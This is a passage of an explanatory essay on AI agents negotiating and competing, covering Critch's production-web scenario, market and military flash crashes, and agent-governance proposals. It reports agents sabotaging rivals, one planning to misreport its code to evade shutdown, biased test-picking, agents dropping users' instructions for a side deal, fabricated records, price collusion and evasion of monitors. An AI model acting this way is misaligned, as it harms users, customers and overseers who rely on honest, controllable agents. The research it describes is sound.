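Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter ones give way. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going because another company will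 fill the place of any that slows down, so fixing or switching off one company's AI would not be enough to stop it.

A faster version of the story is about negotiation. A company releases free bargaining software, and people use it to create organisations that run themselves and make deals by email. These organisations become very good at it. Three of them are expanding their factories across the planet and might come into conflict, so they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. The machines avoid a war, as the hopeful case predicts, but the people die because they were not party to the deal.

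Critch offers these stories as illustrations of a mechanism. A later reviewer admired the post but objected that Critch assumes businesses will always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may rebel.

### Would companies abandon their owners?

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, raised the main objection in the comments below the post. He asked why the shareholders in the story end up with nothing. A company whose AI served its owners would also automate and join the trading network, but it would use its profits for their benefit. If food and oxygen were running out, the AI would work to secure them to keep the shareholders alive. Christiano also thought competition was too weak to force people out. By his rough estimate, someone who saved 95% of their income in an economy where the average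 was 99% would lose only about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

Critch replied that the drift happens through decisions the owners approve. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but a company that was the only one to keep them would fall behind its competitors. The boards fail to reach an agreement, and Critch notes that one obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors.

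Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of an AI failing to serve its owners. He thought solving that problem would remove most of the danger. Another commenter added that a few powerful governments, warned by their own AI advisers, could force a slowdown to save themselves. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10% chance that rival societies would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century.

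Much of the disagreement is about how much work it takes to check an automated company's decisions. If a small team can review them in a couple of days, most companies could probably keep doing it, and laws could require it of the rest. If a review takes months, companies would be under much more pressure to skip it. Although Critch fears coordination between machines, he wants more research on bargaining, because in his story the companies agree easily about production while their owners fail to agree on a limit.

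### Agents that respond alike

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described a less extreme version in *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June about how AI agents might threaten financial stability. She warned that agents which respond similarly to the same trigger could make prices swing more widely when markets are already under stress, especially if their objectives have drifted from those their owners set.

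In the 2010 Flash Crash, a large sale pushed the market down and other firms then reacted to the fall. Agents built on similar models could instead all start selling after reading the same headline, without reacting to one another. Experiments are needed to show how alike agents really are. The Bank of England is running some with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though she thinks this could change quickly.

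She also said that relying on a person to approve every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". One reason is that approving each purchase would defeat the purpose of asking an agent to keep the fridge full. In fast markets, a person would also have little idea what they were approving. After the Flash Crash, a dedicated SEC team needed about three months to assemble the share-trading data for one afternoon, and experts told Berman that nobody could reconstruct it to the millisecond.

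Even a perfectly informed supervisor would see only one firm's trades. Many of the firms that stopped trading in 2010 had people in charge, and their caution was part of the problem. Breeden therefore suggested looking at safeguards for the whole market, such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when a set limit is crossed, or kill switches, which would stop it if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Exchanges and regulators have the authority to install these safeguards in financial markets, but there is no exchange to install them for agents that trade copyright licences or delivery slots across the open internet.

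## The case that the outcome depends on the rules around the agents

People who hold the third view think whether negotiation between machines is safe depends on the rules around it. They expect the same agents to settle disputes under one set of rules and cause harm under another, so they ask who sets the rules and how far that authority extends.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed the rules but kept the same agents. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models ran competing firms and repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. Earlier research had found that such models tend to divide the market between them, so that neither firm has to compete. In some runs, nothing discouraged this. In others, the models' instructions banned collusion. In the rest, a separate program examined the public market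 results and applied penalties from a published list when it found signs of coordination.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without governance and in 5.6% of those with enforced penalties. The written ban alone made no reliable difference. Each set of rules had 90 runs across six pairings of models, so the result doesn't depend on one model's behaviour. But the simulation made enforcement easier because the enforcer could see every outcome and penalise either firm, and a real enforcer would need the same powers.

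### How an agent economy starts and how far its shocks travel

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies markets of AI agents by two properties. The first is origin, meaning whether people design the market or it arises by accident as they adopt agents. The second is *permeability*, or how easily events in the agents' economy affect the human economy and vice versa.

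The simulated market in *Institutional AI* was designed and sealed, so no real customer paid more when its firms colluded. A designed economy can also be permeable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest trials in which agents would manage a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles, where mistakes would affect real people. An accidental economy might stay fairly separate if people found it hard to trade with agents, for instance because agents paid each other in credits that no shop accepted. The pricing programs at German petrol stations are an example of an accidental and permeable economy, because nobody designed a market of interacting programs and drivers paid for the higher margins.

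Tomašev and colleagues expect the accidental, permeable kind of agent economy to become the norm unless people act to prevent it. They warn that a flash crash in such an economy could cause widespread financial harm outside it. Sealing the economy completely would make it useless, so they look for partial barriers. One is a separate currency for agents, which owners could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision.

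No single company or government controls permeability. If one bank isolates its agents and its rivals do not, shocks can still reach the wider economy through the rivals. Changing permeability requires many parties to agree, and the company boards in Critch's story failed to do so.

Rules also affect who gains from bargaining. Early studies suggest that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time. Ideally, nobody would then prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They concede that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly with the same budget.

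### Four layers of protection

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed plan. Krier is a co-author, so the hopeful view and this one overlap.

The plan addresses the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first emerge from a network of more limited agents. One agent might find a company's filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a coordinator combines the results into a report that none of them could produce alone. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group can do. The plan therefore has agents trade inside a controlled market with four layers of defence.

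*Market design* is meant to prevent harmful group behaviour. Agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels, and each has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Fees discourage agents from burdening others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee to add text that was 95% redundant to a shared database, because clutter makes everyone's searches less accurate and more expensive. Automatic pauses are meant to interrupt cascades.

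*Baseline agent safety* aims to keep out agents that are unreliable on their own. Before entering the market, an agent must show that it resists manipulation and that authorised overseers can stop both the agent and any work it has passed to other agents.

*Monitoring and oversight* is meant to catch failures the designers did not foresee. Software checks for warning signs, such as a sudden jump in the problems a group can solve or a tight cluster of agents accumulating computing power. Trained people can then investigate and intervene. The exact triggers are kept secret because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

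*Regulation* deals with problems that the market's operators cannot settle themselves, such as who pays when many agents jointly cause harm, what to do about a group that becomes too powerful, and how to stop agents from moving to countries with weak rules. Its tools include liability law, insurance that costs more for riskier agents, and international standards.

The layers make up for each other's weaknesses only if they fail for different reasons. If the overseers run on the same model as the agents, one flaw could make both fail. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, which gives careless competitors an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents.

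They also suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate the interactions between agents, whereas a single system's internal reasoning is hard to inspect. This advantage applies only to agents inside the market, and agents could escape through any of the channels that make the market useful. They could also generate more requests than human reviewers can check. Many of the proposed safeguards still need to be developed and tested.

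### One owner, several owners and no common authority

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, start from the authority that already exists. They work at the Gradient Institute and wrote the report for Australia's industry department. They sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

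- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations accept common rules, much as airlines from different countries follow shared aviation standards.
- **Open environments:** agents meet strangers through public infrastructure, and no central authority governs them.

A company can change tiers without noticing. If it builds a customer-service agent to serve people and a customer sends an agent instead, the company's agent is now dealing with one the company does not control.

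In AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace, a falsehood spread among agents run by one operator. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real, and each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. The operator later banned o3 after months of similar fabrications.

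The operator was free to record where each file came from, restore an earlier version of the workspace or shut down all four agents. If the agents had belonged to four companies working together, each company could have inspected and corrected only its own agent, and any wider control would have had to come from their agreement or from the platform they shared. On the open internet, the false list might have reached agents whose owners had never heard of the event and had made no such agreement.

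| Control | One owner | Several owners under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracing the false list** | The owner's logs can cover every step | Companies can combine signed logs | Works only for agents with identities that others can verify |
| **Testing the agents together** | The owner can test the whole group | The agreement can require joint tests | Testers can only imitate strangers' agents |
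| **Reversing the damage** | The owner can restore an earlier state | Each company restores its own systems and disputes the rest | Each owner can restore only its own systems |
| **Stopping the spread** | The owner can shut down every agent | A shared platform can suspend agents | Each owner can stop only its own agents |

In the open environment, an owner can still limit its agents' permissions and spending, and have them treat every outside message as untrusted. These precautions protect the owner, but they don't correct the false list anywhere else.

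### What no one can do in open environments

Reid and colleagues identify several jobs in open environments that no existing organisation can do, such as issuing identities to all agents. The technical standards exist, but no issuer is widely trusted, and a company that sells agents has little reason to identify those it does not control. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, because no one stays in contact with everyone who might check it. Without reliable identities, one owner can easily pose as many separate people. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

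No one can halt a cascade that crosses many platforms. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, and software registries can withdraw a faulty release, but the operators of different agent platforms have no forum for coordinating such steps. It is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that ordered a general halt and interrupted other people's business. If an agent copied itself and paid for its own computing power, no one could force every host to shut the copies down.

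Such problems are also hard to monitor. A marketplace can monitor all the agents that trade on it, but no single platform carries all the communication between agents on the internet. Agents may also gradually adopt compressed messages that people cannot read, and no one is responsible for keeping the messages readable.

Part of this account is about the future. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives and found that, in mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. But agents already operate in open environments. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things for them.

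### The return of the central planner

Supporters of free bargaining can object that designed rules bring back central planning. Krier wants agents to negotiate partly because no official knows what each resident would accept. Under the four-layer plan, someone would have to set the fee for cluttering a database. Tomašev and colleagues admit that redundant data is sometimes useful, so the right fee depends on the case. Whoever ran the directory of permitted agents could shut out competitors. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of these central systems and use them to harm others.

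The objection is stronger when designers choose goals as well as limits. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes "mission economies", in which markets would steer agents towards public aims such as reducing plastic pollution. Tomašev and colleagues report criticisms that similar government missions may favour chosen companies or harm one goal while pursuing another. They also cite a traffic study in which the best overall result required decentralised competition. A planner controlling most of the vehicles could not find a strategy that both served individual interests and withstood competition.

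Rules can limit agents without choosing their deals, just as a speed limit does not tell drivers where to go. Several bodies could also share oversight. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes "regulatory markets", in which the public sets safety goals and licensed private auditors and insurers compete to check that agents meet them. This would spread power more widely, but auditors competing for customers might be lenient, so someone would need to check the auditors.

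Participants can also write rules for themselves. *AgentCity* (2026) cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's experiments with people sharing a common resource. Groups earned 37% of the best possible return when they could not communicate, and 97–100% when they could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties. The people in those experiments could not escape penalties by leaving and returning under another name, but an agent without a fixed identity can.

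### Rules where no one is in charge

Critics who expect shared failures object instead that rules require an authority, which open environments lack. The penalties in *Institutional AI* worked because neither firm could escape the program that applied them. The four-layer plan assumes that someone can decide which agents enter the market. In an open environment, an owner who dislikes the rules can move the agent to another market.

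Reid and colleagues propose *polycentric governance*, in which many independent authorities operate side by side and participants choose which standards to adopt. They take Let's Encrypt as their example, a free automated service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. It became nearly universal without authority over the whole web, which suggests that a useful public service can spread voluntarily. But a certificate confirms only who controls a web address, and agents would also need trustworthy records of past behaviour and some way to exclude those that cheat.

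Agents might create authorities of their own. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) tests this with a simple game. Agents can work alone or join a group that shares a fixed cost, but the group's leader can take money from its members. Members who notice can leave, which raises the leader's share of the cost.

This threat weakens as the group grows. If the cost is 60, each agent in a group of three pays 20. When one leaves, the other two pay 30 each, so the leader loses 10 per round. In a group of ten, one departure raises each share only from 6 to about 6.67. In general, for a cost *κ* and a group of *m* agents, one departure costs the leader *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)) per round. A group therefore has to be large enough to be worth joining but small enough for the loss of a member to deter its leader. The maximum size is smaller if members rarely detect the theft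 or must wait longer before leaving.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with 30 language-model agents in each. Competing groups repeatedly formed without anyone imposing them, which counts against the claim that rules need a single ruler. But agents gathered under a few leaders who then exploited them, so members left and new groups formed. Two versions of GPT-6 were about equally willing to lead, but in identical situations the larger one was more likely to start exploiting members. Voluntary authorities may therefore need outside checks, and in an open environment there is nobody to provide them.

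Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to set up an identity service for agents, but none has taken on the job. They argue that such shared infrastructure is cheaper to build while open environments are still forming, and may be impossible to add once large populations of agents are operating without it.

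## Does faster bargaining remove the causes of conflict?

Fearon blamed wars mainly on private information and commitment problems. Faster bargaining helps with these only if it also changes what each side can prove or commit to.

### A bargain that more offers cannot save

Take states A and B again, which dispute territory worth 100 and would each lose 10 by fighting. This time A has a new weapon that B does not know about. A knows it has a 0.8 chance of winning, so it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and will not settle for less. B thinks A's chance is only 0.5, so it expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war and will concede at most 60. The two sides fight, although both would do better with any deal that gave A between 70 and 90.

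Their agents could exchange a million offers in a second and still not settle, because no offer would change B's estimate. A could tell B about the weapon, but a weak A would make the same claim to get better terms, so B has no reason to believe A.

B's caution is sensible. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.2 chance. A strong A will accept no less than 70, and a weak A no less than 10. If B offers 70, A accepts either way and B keeps 30. If B offers 10, a weak A accepts and B keeps 90, but a strong A fights and B can expect only 10. The low offer gives B 50 on average, so B does better by running a 50% risk of war than by offering enough to avoid it.

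When A refuses a low offer, B can take this as a sign of strength only if refusing would hurt a weak A, for instance by keeping its ports closed for another month. If the next offer arrives a millisecond later, a weak A loses nothing by refusing too. Faster bargaining could therefore make it harder for B to find out whether A is weak or strong.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Economists have known since the 1980s that private information blocks some good deals however people bargain. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller with a single object and one possible buyer, under these conditions:

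- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the range of values it might have for the other.
- The two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a trade makes sense.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that under these conditions no bargaining rules can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The buyer gains by understating its value and the seller by overstating its own, and sometimes these misstatements prevent a sale. The proof covers bargaining of any length and speed because a broker who collected both sides' values in private could reproduce the outcome of any procedure. They therefore needed to examine only procedures that use such a broker.

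In one example, a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an object, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Both name a price in secret, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller's best strategy is to ask for two thirds of its value plus 25, and the buyer's is to bid two thirds of its value plus 8.33. If the object is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, the seller asks 51.67 and the buyer bids 48.33, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a total gain of 20. They trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. No other rules would give these two traders a larger total gain on average.

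The traders in this example still capture about 84% of the possible gains, because the deals they miss are the least valuable ones. More generally, McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that traders with private information can still capture at least half the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

The theorem fits Krier's street well. The residents' agent does not know what a detour would cost the truck, and the truck's agent does not know how much the residents value quiet. Easier negotiation lets them start bargaining, but both still have a reason to exaggerate. A city could pay them to be honest, but in the example above it would have to contribute about 17, which equals the two traders' average combined gain when every beneficial trade goes through. The theorem applies less directly to A and B, who disagree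 about a single fact, A's chance of winning, and not about how much each values the land.

### What proof changes

If A can prove its strength, B will concede up to 90, which makes the failed bargain possible again. If a strong A always shows its evidence, B can also conclude that an A that shows none is weak. Economists call this *unraveling*, and under favourable conditions it reveals all the private information.

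But sometimes proving one fact reveals another that a rival could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army is strong but has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival does not attack the weak point, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also learn where the weak point is. The country therefore turns them away, and if the rival already thought the army was unlikely to be strong, the two go to war.

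In Di Giovanni and Clifton's remedy, each side submits a program that can read the other's program, as in Tennenholtz's game. The program reveals its owner's secret only if the other program has committed to the agreed deal, which would include leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise it withholds the secret and punishes the opponent. Di Giovanni and Clifton proved a counterpart of Tennenholtz's theorem for players with private information. Such programs can sustain some outcomes with no missed deals, even in cases covered by the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, because the programs disclose the true values and nobody can lie about them.

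Di Giovanni and Clifton presented this as an upper limit on cooperation and noted in 2023 that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. Disclosure between states also requires inspection, because cryptography might prove that a file lists 500 missiles but not that the missiles exist.

### Promises and commitment races

Two sides can know all the same facts and still fight. Suppose A and B agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6 today and will rise to 0.8 next year, when A finishes a new fleet. B expects 30 from fighting now. A offers B 40 permanently, but once the fleet is ready, A could threaten war and push B down to 10. Unless B values the year of peace very highly, B does better to fight now. A would willingly promise never to reopen the deal, but nothing would bind A to that promise. Faster talks do not solve this commitment problem.

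A machine that could bind itself permanently would solve the commitment problem, because it could install a program that kept to the split it originally agreed to. But the same ability makes threats more effective, as Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem*.

In the first version of the dispute, when A's chance was 0.6 and both sides knew it, they could agree on any split that gave A between 50 and 70. If A irreversibly commits to fight unless it gets 69, B gives in, because the remaining 31 is better than the 30 it expects from a war. If B commits first to fight unless it keeps 49, A has to accept 51. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other. If both do so without knowing of the other's commitment, their demands add up to 118, more than the 100 available, and they fight, even though both preferred many possible deals to war. Kokotajlo compares this to the game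 of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do so at the same time, they crash.

An agent is first, in this sense, if it commits before learning what the other side has committed to, even if the other side committed earlier. This gives it a reason to commit early, while it still knows little. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish bullies. They use slightly different textbook formulas for a fair share, so each treats the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, neither can back out of a war.

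Kokotajlo argues that even a clever system might commit before it sees the disaster coming, because the pressure to commit applies before it has finished thinking. He also argues that a program could be more likely than a person to carry out a devastating threat, since hardly anyone can summon lifelong resolve at will, whereas a program could acquire it through a change to its code. The argument is theoretical. He is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, and he doesn't claim that they are the most likely outcome.

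One proposed remedy is a compulsory waiting period. Each side announces its commitment, which becomes binding only if that side confirms it at the end of the period. A and B would see that 69 and 49 add up to more than 100, and each could back down on condition that the other did. But the delay could start new races, and it gives up some of the speed that was supposed to help.

Designers could also build agents that give their best terms to opponents whose code is visibly designed to reach a fair split, so that greedy commitments would bring no advantage. This requires both sides to have similar ideas of fairness. It also requires each agent to study the other before committing, which the race to commit first discourages.

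A blog post about superintelligent AI, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), suggested that an agent could avoid predicting its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might prevent disaster when two demands overlap slightly, such as 61 and 40 out of 100.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

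Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on how AI agents behave when their instructions conflict. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own machine, and told each copy to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

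With every model, the agents soon decided that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version report that it was written in TypeScript, so that the TypeScript agent's script would not shut it down.

The runs ended in one of four ways:

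- **Force:** one agent locked the others out, for example by cancelling their access.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the dispute.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

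Greater capability did not by itself prevent conflict. According to Anthropic, the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, and more capable models can use force sooner. In many successful runs, the agents stopped fighting because they discovered that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They then apologised in shared files, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. The agents had not known what each other's instructions said. Unlike a state that exaggerates its army, they had little reason to hide this information, so their problem was easier than the one A and B face.

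In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament to see which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". After it won, the other two kept their word and handed over the program, even though no court enforced the deal. But in doing so, they abandoned their users' instructions in favour of a deal the agents had made among themselves.

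The 98% figure does not measure how often real conflicts between agents end peacefully, or how often they occur. The researchers wrote a conflict into every run, although they based it on behaviour they had seen in real use. All three agents were also copies of one model, which may make a truce easier to reach than between agents from rival companies. A commentator who shared the study on the forum LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. If so, the result would show that training can produce truces, but agents without that training might behave differently.

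### A market where the fastest offer wins

When agents do make deals quickly, the deals may not be good ones. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. Some customers wanted a Mexican restaurant and others a contractor. One customer asked for crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent had to search for restaurants, question their agents, compare their offers and pay. The researchers counted the purchase as worth something to her only if it met every requirement, and they subtracted the price from that value.

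Some results support the hopeful view. Models from the leading companies did better than a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu, because they could ask about what the menu left out. When the researchers supplied the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers.

But the agents usually took the first offer they received, 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of a first offer over a third at 10 to 30 times, although it was about 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor. In such a market, a business may gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or cutting its prices. These rates don't measure how much customers lost by ignoring later offers.

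More choice also made the results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on a setting that allowed little reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait for more offers before choosing. A marketplace could also remove the advantage of answering first by holding all offers for one minute and then showing them together in random order.

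People may not notice when an agent bargains badly for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week in a market like Craigslist. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and that the deals were worth more than $4,000. Sellers whose agents ran on the stronger model, Opus 4.5, earned an average of $2.68 more per item, and buyers with that model paid $2.45 less. Employees with the weaker model, Haiku 4.5, did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

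### Deals that harm people outside them

Anthropic also studied collusion, using a pricing game in which three to eight agents each bought goods at a wholesale price of 10 and resold them to maximise their own profit. In standard theory, sellers of identical goods undercut each other until they charge close to the wholesale price.

When the agents had a private channel, they quickly began to collude. In the first round, one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. So a ban on private messages would not have protected customers in this game. Anthropic does not report how much the customers overpaid.

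Trading programs can also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense without exchanging any messages. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes simulations that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The simulated speculators are much simpler than language models. Each program keeps a table of estimated profits for every action in every situation, and updates it with the result of each action it tries.

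The first simulations are from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. Several programs act as speculators with private information about an asset. If they all trade heavily on it, they quickly move the price against themselves and earn little. A cartel would trade less heavily, and the programs learned to do the same. When the market had little random trading, they learned that heavy trading would push the price past a threshold and cause the others to trade aggressively in return. When the market had a lot of random trading, they stopped trading aggressively after a few bad results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". The programs did not collude when there was a moderate amount of random trading. When they did collude, the asset became harder for others to trade, and its price carried less information about its value.

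In later simulations, the programs could also plan ahead, and they learned to profit from investors who buy because a price is rising. Suppose good news raises an asset's true value from 100 to 110. The programs all buy, and these investors join in, pushing the price to 120. The programs then sell to the investors before the price falls back to 110.

Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* why such a scheme should be hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has a reason to abandon the plan, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing anyone who abandoned it. The programs nevertheless found trading rules that sustained the scheme. When many investors followed price trends, the programs made the market much less stable.

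Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets, because an algorithm works the same way there as in an experiment. But the investors around it might behave differently. People who repeatedly lost money by following trends might stop, which would remove the source of the profit. Researchers cannot yet settle the question with market data, because they do not know which traders use which algorithms.

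Regulators usually look for communication or intent before they treat similar behaviour as collusion. These programs sent no messages and had no instructions to collude, so Goldstein thinks regulators may need a different approach. One example is the enforcement program in *Institutional AI*, which relied only on public market results.

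## Would automated contact calm or speed up a military crisis?

Goldstein's simulations of trading programs imitate markets that a regulator can change. The drones, warships and missile defences of rival states also react to one another, but no regulator has power over both sides, and a bad interaction could start a war.

### How a flash war could start

A *flash war* would be a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can control. The idea is modelled on the 2010 Flash Crash. Its best-known proponent is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. An early version appears in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank where Scharre works.)

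Suppose states A and B both patrol a disputed island with armed drones. A programs its drones to jam any aircraft that tracks them with radar, and B programs its drones to fire at any source of jamming. Each rule seems defensive, but when the drones meet, a routine radar sweep leads to a shot within a second or so. Neither side could have discovered this in testing, because each keeps its programming secret from the other.

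The two sides also compete over speed. If A's drones wait a minute for an officer's approval and B's fire at once, A loses its drones. So A stops requiring approval, and B, expecting this, looks for ways to react even faster. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz warn in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that this pressure could lead even reluctant militaries to remove people from decisions.

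A stock exchange can pause every trader at once, but Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is no way to call a timeout in war. If only one side switches off its drones, the other side's drones can destroy them.

Small parts of this already exist. Since at least the 1980s, warships have carried missile defences that fire by themselves once a person turns them on, because missiles arrive too fast for a person to respond. Scharre imagines this kind of machine combat spreading along a whole front, perhaps over several decades.

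Keeping a person in charge of each decision may not be enough. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* (Brown, Gould and Hamilton) describes an AI system that reports Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan and proposes several responses. The commander has only minutes, too little time to verify the report, so human approval may become a formality.

The comparison with the stock market is imperfect, because trading firms made the Flash Crash worse by withdrawing, whereas armed forces that withdrew would usually calm a crisis. The crash is not evidence that automated reactions tend towards violence.

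### What slows automation down

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that militaries will ever automate war to this extent. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he argues that AI succeeds in business because companies have plenty of data and can agree on what they want. Militaries have less data to work with, because wars are rare and differ from one another and enemies hide what they are doing. Commanders and politicians also disagree about the goal. Lindsay adds that AI works best on problems that change slowly, so using it to speed up war would make it less effective.

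His main precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence project of the 1980s known as Star Wars. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make its software reliable. The software would face weapons and decoys whose features the designers didn't know, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Programmers often fix military software in the field, but they would have had no time to do so in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

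Lindsay counted long chains of reasoning among the obstacles to automation, but AI has since become much better at them. His point about disagreement and missing data still holds, though he accepts that automation can work on stable, well-defined problems. Defending a ship against an incoming missile is close to being such a problem. His argument therefore counts more against automating command decisions than against automating weapons, and automated weapons alone might be enough to cause a flash war.

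Scharre agrees that armed forces are conservative. Cavalry officers were reluctant to adopt tanks, and many American officers today want people to stay in control. But he thinks that what works in battle will eventually decide the matter, so caution that lasts through years of peace could disappear in the first weeks of a war.

Fast decisions also help only when waiting does harm. A nuclear missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so a government gains little by responding within a second and can use the time to check that the missile exists. In 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and ground radars detected nothing, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre fears that an automated system would have followed its programming. But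 a system that automatically compared the satellite and radar data might never have raised the alarm.

This argument is weaker where one side can destroy the other's forces before they are used. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the defence analyst Tom Shugart points out that a smaller navy may become the larger one within minutes by landing a surprise missile salvo. A government that fears such a salvo has a reason to act before any missile is launched.

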